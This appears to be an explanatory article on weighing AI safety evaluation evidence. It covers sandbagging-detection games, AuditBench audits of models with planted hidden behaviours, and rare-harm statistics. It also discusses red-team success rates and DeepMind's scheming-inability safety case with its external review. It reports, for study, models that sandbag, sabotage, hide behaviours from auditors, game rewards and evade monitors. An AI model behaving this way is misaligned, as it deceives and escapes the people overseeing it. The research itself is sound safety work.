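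### Training on a single correct answer

Once the blue team was allowed to train the models, it took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and reran the test. Cedar improved sharply, with the largest gains on the tasks where it had been underperforming the most. The team raised its estimate from 25% to 96%.

A good method can mislead investigators who apply it to the wrong task, as happened with Oak. The team had no time to train Oak on the hacking tasks, so it trained Oak on other tasks. Oak's hacking did not improve, because it sandbagged so selectively. The team then lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, wrongly clearing a model it had correctly suspected. After the game, the researchers found that a single hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

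This training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tasks it covered, but it also improved some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, which kept it under suspicion, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning moves. The size of an improvement also did not show how much a model had been hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, far less than the training did.

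These false alarms matter less in a capability evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can hack a computer can use the higher score even if the model just needed an example and wasn't sandbagging. But the false alarms matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model was deceiving its evaluators.

Taylor and colleagues' results give fairly strong support to relying on one method. They think training on every relevant task would probably have exposed Oak and lowered suspicion of Yew, leaving only Baobab wrongly flagged. Four correct answers out of five would have been much better than the blue team achieved by combining several methods. The team also had some reason to favour this method in advance, having tried it on the practice models.

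However, the researchers tested only two sandbagging models in the main game, both made from the same Llama model. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. A model might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then go back to underperforming elsewhere. Evaluators also need a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

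Shenoy and colleagues later tried their introspection adapter on Cedar and Oak. With the adapter attached, the two models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models with other planted behaviours. A single such response would only roughly double the odds that a model was sandbagging. The adapter works only on models made from the same base model as Cedar and Oak, so it could not be tested on Baobab, Maple or Yew, which had misled the blue team.

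### Thirteen configurations on 56 models

AuditBench has enough models to compare average success rates, at least for one type of investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations, which were chat alone and chat with one of 12 extra tools. The table gives the results for chat alone and for eight of the tools.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
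|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that someone else began, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
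| Steering activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Petri is an open-source program in which one AI model acts out test scenarios with another. It did slightly worse than chat alone. Honesty steering did much worse, even though it has deeper access.

The averages hide large differences between models. The agent did best on models trained on documents and then trained by the milder method not to confess. It identified 51.3% of their behaviours across all tools, and 86.6% with the best tool. White-box tools raised the average on these models from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%.

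The average fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall ranking therefore depends mainly on the easier models. If a dangerous model resembled the hardest ones, an evaluator who used the top-ranked tool would gain almost nothing over chatting with the model.

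On AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter needs deeper access than a black-box tool because it adds new weights to the model, so its success counts against any general rule that black-box tools are better.

Its 59% should not be compared with the 58.0% in the table, because Shenoy and colleagues used an earlier release of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in the data for the stronger training against confession. In about 11% of the examples, the model learned to write the user's next message instead of its own, and some models began inventing replies from users. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. They had found the fault by looking through investigation transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted, which the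 success rates alone could not reveal.

### Evidence that investigators failed to use

A tool can reveal useful evidence and still fail to help an investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They tested each tool separately to see whether its output pointed towards the planted behaviour, and then tested whether the agent did better with the tool. Several tools that performed well in the first test helped the agent little in the second.

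The agent often did not use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Adding the helper raised the success rate by more than 20 points without providing deeper access to the model. A comparison between "black-box" and "white-box" tools can therefore partly reflect how much work went into making each one usable.

The agent could also miss the meaning of good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder detected features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent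 interpreted it as flattery.

Other tools distracted the agent from methods that would have worked. With Petri's summaries available, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. Many of its questions were about ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviours, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so this is partly a mismatch between the tool and the task.

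The investigator in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools, which could change the ranking.

A human investigator did much better in a separate game at Anthropic, although on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with automatic scores and summaries. A researcher who usually works on such audits then had two hours to judge all five models, and judged every one correctly.

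On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent to sabotage, and had usually marked those conversations correctly. But even the harmless models behaved oddly in many conversations, so the evidence did not stand out in the overall averages and was left out of the final summary. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

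For example, suppose a saboteur scores 10 out of 10 for misbehaviour in 5 of 2,000 conversations and 1 in all the others, for an average of 1.02. A harmless but erratic model that scores 2 in a tenth of its conversations and 1 in the rest averages 1.10, so it looks worse. An auditor who read the five highest-scoring conversations from each model could easily tell them apart.

### What a weaker tool can add

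Petri did worse than plain chat overall but better on some behaviours. One set of AuditBench models agreed with users even when the users were wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without it. Another set withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the agent identified this behaviour in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues always tested the extra tools one at a time. We can roughly estimate what an auditor might gain by running two separate investigations and keeping the guesses from both, if we assume that success in one does not affect the chance of success in the other.

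| Investigation | Finds excessive agreement | Finds concern for animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, once | 27% | 94% | 60% |
| Chat with Petri, once | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Chat alone, twice | 46% | over 99% | 73% |
| Chat with Petri, twice | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

Using both methods is better than repeating plain chat, but repeating Petri appears to do just as well as using both on average. This result is probably too favourable to repetition, because every Petri run on a given model used the same 50 saved conversations, and a second run would probably miss whatever those conversations had missed. The 64 runs also covered four models, some of which may have been much harder than others, which would make all the combined figures too high. Two runs also produce 20 guesses instead of 10, so the auditor would have more false leads to check.

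Other comparisons differ on how often a tool finds something that other tools miss. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. But three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, so the autoencoder was not needed. By contrast, no white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent succeeded by having the model write the user's messages. The model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked whether the model treated them differently.

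### Planted behaviours and those that arise in training

All these results could be misleading if planted behaviours are unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 responses Gemma described them as the upper and lower limits, although the arithmetic did not use them that way. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

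Karvonen and colleagues then showed an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which is far stronger than the investigator in AuditBench. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to find better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found none.

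Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves unusual traces. If researchers train a model to keep the word "moon" secret, a tool may find the idea of the moon in its activations during a conversation about cooking. An investigator only has to notice that the idea is out of place. In the Gemma example, nothing looked out of place, because the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. The investigator had to learn that those names caused the mistake, and the tools rarely revealed causes. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

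This is a serious problem for the tools, but the test differs from an audit in two ways. Auditors usually have to discover what a model does, whereas these agents already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it. Real auditors can also alter the prompt or the activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents do this because it would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The result is therefore strong evidence against using these tools to explain an ordinary mistake, but weaker evidence against using them to find a hidden objective.

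Results may not even carry over from one planted behaviour to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite Szablewski and colleagues (2026), who found that what interpretability tools reveal about a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it. The large gap between the easiest and hardest models in AuditBench is consistent with this.

Evidence from real models is more encouraging but harder to check. During Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up and found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop the tool, reply that Claude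 Opus could have proposed this explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool helped the researchers find a real fault, but they might have found it without the tool.

The tool's plain-English descriptions can also create false confidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often fit the general theme of a text but got details wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such errors by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training made the tool better at reconstructing activations but worse at some auditing tasks, such as recognising when a book was written. A developer who judged the tool by its training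 score would therefore have thought it was still improving.

A training-based method has given more promising results on unplanted behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but allow only a small fraction, p, of the trainable weights to change. They then calculate

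R = (strength of the behaviour after training a fraction p) / (strength after training all of the weights).

A value near 1 means the small change was almost as effective as the full one, which suggests the model already had the tendency.

Kane and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered this behaviour but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma, which tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation, from two models that do not.

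If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. The best range was 3% to 10% for most of the planted behaviours in the first experiments, but 10% to 50% for laziness. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, although Kane and colleagues had selected models that already displayed their behaviour fairly clearly.

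With this method, the auditor does not need to know what triggers a behaviour, but must still think of the behaviour before writing the examples. The method could therefore complement a tool that suggests possible behaviours, such as Petri or a natural language autoencoder. Kane and colleagues argue that auditors should combine methods that work in different ways, but they have not yet compared theirs with other tools in a realistic audit.

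## Why one dangerous result can outweigh many clean ones

Suppose that five teams test whether a model can break into a company's network. Four fail to get it to break in, but the fifth succeeds twice while engineers watch. The model can therefore break in, even though a majority vote would conclude that it can't. Unlike Du Bois's estimates of a household's income, which could be too high or too low, tests of ability mostly err by missing an ability, because that is much easier than finding one that isn't there.

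Multiplying odds handles this case better than voting. Suppose the fifth team's method detects the ability in 60% of models that have it and gives a false positive for 1% of those that lack it. Its success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 60. If the other four methods each detect the ability in only 10% of the models that have it and never give false positives, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.9. If the model had a 10% chance of having the ability before testing, the five results together raise that chance to 81%, assuming they are independent. But if the other four methods were each as likely to detect the ability as the fifth, the chance would be only 15%, and the evaluator would need to check the success carefully.

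### Ability scores as lower bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that passing a test shows a model has an ability, but failing one doesn't set an upper limit on that ability. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools through which it works, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The highest score is the best evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, while the average of the three scores, 59%, isn't a useful estimate of anything.

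The amount of computing a tester allows also affects the result. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats them as lower bounds, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the same. METR's time horizons are also lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolding for two of the models they tested and less on the others.

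Extra effort does not always raise scores much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, reports that raising the budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain depended on feedback. Letting models resubmit their answers added 25.2 points if the software told them whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if it didn't. A hacker often has this kind of feedback, because an exploit either works or fails, but a patient asking for medical advice usually doesn't. Evaluators should therefore prioritize the strongest elicitation that a real user could manage for the task.

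One dangerous result can outweigh many clean ones when the question is what a model can do. To find out which of two models is better, OpenAI recommends testing both with the same tools and budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget, so a comparison on a small one can still mislead.

### Why no single test can show that a model lacks an ability

Someone with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind by calling red and green cards the same colour. A colour-blind person can't fake normal vision for long, because an examiner will eventually show them two cards they can't tell apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a similar result for AI evaluations. A model that makes finer distinctions than its evaluator can answer as though it didn't, but a model that makes coarser ones will eventually give an answer that reveals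 this. Tests of behaviour can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but they can establish a maximum only if the model cooperates.

The proof shows only what is possible. It assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things and can work out a convincing imitation, and perhaps few real models do either. But Cedar, the sandbagging model in Taylor and colleagues' game, fooled its investigators until they trained it on a correct answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that the tests available in 2025 could not reliably show that a model lacked a particular dangerous ability or tendency.

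Evaluators can defend a narrower claim, that nobody with access to the model could make it do X. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if evaluators try harder than any attacker and have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they doubted that evaluations in 2024 were good enough. The claim also fails if someone steals the model's weights, and it doesn't cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities no human managed to bring out.

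Using several evaluation methods is most useful for testing claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, had too small a budget, refused, or hid what it could do. Testing with a larger budget can rule out the budget explanation, testing a version without safeguards can rule out refusal, and fine-tuning may rule out hidden ability. Mahran shows that adding a monitor to a group lets the group distinguish more cases only if the new monitor separates cases that none of the others can.

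### How often a model misbehaves

When an evaluation measures a propensity, one harmful answer shows that the behaviour is possible, but a developer also needs to know how common it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%. A rare behaviour can still matter in wide use. If people send a million such requests a day, a rate of one in a million means about one harmful answer a day.

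The rate also depends on the mix of situations in the test, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out. Suppose a model flatters 20% of users who show it poems and 2% of those who show it code. A test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 11%. If 90% of real users brought code and the rest brought poems, the true rate would be 3.8%.

Prompts chosen to provoke a model are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. They compared this simulation with a standard set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared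 with 54% for the provocative prompts, which is little better than chance.

The simulated rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward through a shortcut. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real tools. Even a method well suited to the question needs to be compared with a simple baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better on most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

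### How many clean answers are enough

Kaur calculates what a clean benchmark is worth. If a model independently gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability p, the chance that it gives none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a dangerous model has harm rate p₁ and an acceptable one has a lower rate p₀, the likelihood ratio of n clean answers is

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The dangerous model is then (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to complete the test with no harmful responses. A perfect score would therefore lower a model's chance of being dangerous only from 10% to 7.9%.

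To find out how many prompts would be enough, we set the ratio equal to a target, τ, and take logarithms:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀).

The approximation holds when both rates are small. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the evaluator needs about ten times as many prompts. The table's figures are based on an acceptable model with half the dangerous model's harm rate.

| Dangerous model's harm rate | Clean prompts that halve the odds of danger | Clean prompts that cut the odds tenfold | Ratio for 520 clean answers | Ratio for exactly one harmful answer in 520 |
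|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

Halving the odds takes about 1.4/p₁ prompts, where p₁ is the harm rate. If that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean answers can't halve them. Kaur calls such a limit an evidential ceiling and assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. Nobody knows whether help with weapons of mass destruction is that rare, but if it is, a larger benchmark of the same kind isn't worth building.

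These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain several versions of the same request. The formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors gives a rough correction. If prompts come in families of ten and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones.

### When a clean record is stronger evidence than one failure

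The last column of the table comes from a similar calculation. The chance of exactly one harmful answer in n prompts is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so its likelihood ratio is

(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When a harm is rare, one failure almost doubles the odds of danger, while a clean record hardly changes them. A clean record is the stronger evidence when the harm is common. Kaur finds that with 520 prompts, a failure and a clean record are equally strong evidence when the harm occurs at a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000.

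If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 100, even the single failure is reassuring. In 520 answers, a dangerous model would give about five harmful ones and an acceptable model would give two or three, so one is fewer than either would usually give. The developer should still investigate that answer, but it isn't evidence that the model has the higher rate.

One failure has little effect here because we are asking which of two failure rates a model has, and models with either rate sometimes fail. If we instead ask whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, Kaur gives a reproduced success a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false success under the test procedure. With ε = 0.02, the ratio is 50, assuming that a capable model would always produce the output during the test. If it would do so only 60% of the time, the ratio is 30. Kaur warns against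 comparing this ratio with one for a clean benchmark result, because the two apply to different questions.

### Finding rare harms with fewer samples

Evaluators may be able to do better than Kaur's ceiling by changing how they sample. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, altering a model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model was 200 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as 1/200 of a case. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

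If this saving also held for much rarer harms, 100,000 samples would be as informative as one or two million, and Kaur's limit would fall to roughly one in a million. That is still untested, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and the altered model must give the same kinds of harmful answers as the original would.

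In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the harmful answers they find to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a model's harm rate on a given prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the different harmful answers gives the minimum, as long as the judge is right that they are harmful. If the first 20 tokens of an answer are already harmful and each had a probability of one half, the rate must be at least about one in a million. Ordinary sampling that finds no harmful answers can only give a minimum of zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer the search towards harmful answers, and the minimum remains valid because they still use the original model's probabilities. The total can't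 show that the rate is low, however many harmful answers they find.

### Why attack success is a misleading measure

Red-teaming reports often give the attack success rate, the share of attempts that provoke a harmful answer. If an attack works on nearly every model, including acceptable ones, its failure on a new model is weak evidence about whether that model is acceptable, even though the high success rate may make the failure seem very reassuring.

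Kaur applies the clean-benchmark formula to whole red-team campaigns, replacing p₁ and p₀ with the chances of provoking harm from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, a campaign that fails to provoke harm has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark for harms that occur once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match it. If the chances are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign has a ratio of 0.67, and five failures in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first kind. The two kinds of campaign differ even more when they succeed, with ratios of 9 and 1.06.

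These figures are illustrative and were not measured from real red teams. To measure the real chances, evaluators need models known to be acceptable as well as models known to be dangerous, and they must count trials correctly. If a tester asks a hundred questions and bases each on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole exchange as one trial.

### Acting on one alarm or waiting for two

A developer needs a rule for what to do when instruments give conflicting results, and the best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that three independent instruments each catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous.

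| Hold back a model if | Dangerous models caught | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released, per 1,000 | Safe models held back, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any instrument raises an alarm | 93.6% | 27.1% | 6 | 244 |
| At least two do | 64.8% | 2.8% | 35 | 25 |
| All three do | 21.6% | 0.1% | 78 | 1 |

All three instruments miss a dangerous model with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so acting on any alarm catches the other 93.6%. For every 1,000 models tested, this rule catches 28.8 more dangerous models than waiting for a majority, but also holds back 218.7 more safe ones. Acting on any alarm is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model does more than 218.7/28.8, or about 7.6, times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That is probably true of a model that could help cause an epidemic, but not of one that is sometimes rude.

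In this example, if one instrument raises an alarm and the other two don't, the chance that the model is dangerous rises only from 10% to 11.6%. The two clean results still count as evidence, but the developer should act on the alarm because missing a dangerous model could do serious harm. If the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, the same three results would put the chance at 52%.

In Kaur's general version of the rule, the developer should release the model only when the odds of danger are at most 1/L, where a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm. Three clean results leave odds of about 1 to 103 in this example, so if a miss is more than 103 times as bad as a false alarm, even a model that passes everything isn't safe enough to release, and the developer would need a better instrument. The rule also determines how large a benchmark must be. Someone who starts at even odds and considers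 a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm needs to bring the odds of danger down to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if a dangerous model's harm rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Acting on any alarm would catch fewer dangerous models if some of them recognised all three tests.

### Checking a dangerous result

Dangerous results can be wrong too, so acting on a single one may seem reckless. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and excluded those in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Leaked answers can also inflate a score, so a score treated as a lower bound on capability may be too high.

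Judges can also produce false findings, especially when an evaluator samples many answers to find rare harms. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers and the evaluator sampled 10,000 answers per request, a harmless model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests. Such errors might account for some of the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B. But the same judge flagged harmful answers from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests, so its error rate can't have been that high for every model.

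Repeating the test removes some mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it solved the task in at least two of five independent runs, which makes a lucky success less likely to count. But repetition may not expose a leaked answer, because the model could find it in every run. A better check is to confirm the result with a different method that people can inspect more easily. Engineers can run the model's exploit on a fresh machine and see whether they get in, and a specialist can read an answer that an automated judge called harmful.

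Suppose such a check confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. A developer who runs it whenever any of the three instruments raises an alarm, and holds back only the models it confirms, catches 84.2% of dangerous models and holds back 2.7% of safe ones. Waiting for a majority of the instruments to raise an alarm holds back about as many safe models but catches only 64.8% of dangerous ones. Skipping the check and holding back every model with an alarm is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

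A failure to confirm a dangerous result clears a model only if the check would probably have confirmed a real danger. With these figures, a failure cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If the second team used weaker tools and could confirm only half of true alarms, a failure would cut the odds by less than half. The team should therefore start with the prompts, tools and budget that produced the original result, and change only how it judges success. Some results can't be safely reproduced in full, such as instructions for a weapon, which nobody should test by building it. In those cases, specialists can check only the harmless steps, and the developer has to decide with more doubt remaining.

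## How developers and reviewers combine evidence in safety decisions

A developer with results from several evaluation methods has to make one decision and justify it to people who did not run the tests. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

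A safety case needs an argument as well as a claim and evidence. A developer might claim that a model cannot help beginners break into a bank's network, and offer as evidence a trial in which 40 beginners failed. The developer then has to explain why these beginners resemble real attackers and why the model performed at its full ability in the trial. Without this argument, even an excellent trial could support the wrong conclusion.

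Lee and colleagues sort the evidence for AI safety cases into seven overlapping families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. Benchmarks and red teaming are empirical, probes are mechanistic, and monitoring after release is operational. A developer could therefore run a dozen benchmarks and have only empirical evidence.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

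In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

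1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

This avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no bad intentions. For the first premise, DeepMind relied on earlier research and an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has usually stopped employees from sabotaging their companies, unless they were exceptionally skilled. For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to hide the evidence after doing something forbidden, and in another it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it.

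The second premise holds if the model lacks either ability, which gives it a margin of safety, but that margin shrinks if both sets of tests can fail for the same reason. Suppose that each set has a 20% chance of wrongly finding an ability absent, and that the first premise has a 10% chance of being false. With one set of tests, the argument would fail 28% of the time. A second, independent set would reduce that to about 14%. But a model that sandbagged could make both sets wrong at once. If half of each set's 20% chance of error came from a shared cause like this, the argument would still fail about 20% of the time.

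### The external review

The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the safety case separately before discussing it, so that their first doubts would be independent.

Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind relied almost exclusively on behavioural tests without arguing that they were enough. Traditional safety engineering combines testing with formal analysis, operating experience, checks on how people built the system, and independent assessment. DeepMind could add another type of evidence or explain why behavioural tests suffice. Barrett and colleagues doubt that an explanation would work, because safety-critical industries often require failure rates of around one in a billion. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. The comparison is fair if the model can hide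 its actions but chose not to during the test. Otherwise it is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, because a model that cannot hide its actions will fail to do so every time, unlike a machine with a rare random fault.

The evidence was also less varied than the number of tests suggested. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could finish its task only by changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the latter, models tried to push people towards a bad decision and succeeded without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

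Barrett and colleagues used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios to weigh the results, but decided against publishing numbers because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. The two reviewers who did this work found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful. When nobody has measured the error rates, reviewers can use likelihood ratios to make themselves consider what else could explain a result, but not to get a trustworthy number.

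The most damaging objection is that the first premise may be false, because severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Barrett and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, well above Knight Capital's loss. Both were accidents, but a misaligned model could disguise sabotage as an accident. If the premise is false, the argument fails even if every test result is correct, so more varied evidence about Gemini's stealth would not help.

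The reviewers also call the case's structure clear and its tests thoughtful, and they commend DeepMind for publishing the tests and admitting weaknesses. DeepMind had raised several of the objections itself, including possible sandbagging and the small number of people it had compared with the model, but it still expected the case to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind played a small direct part in the review. It clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

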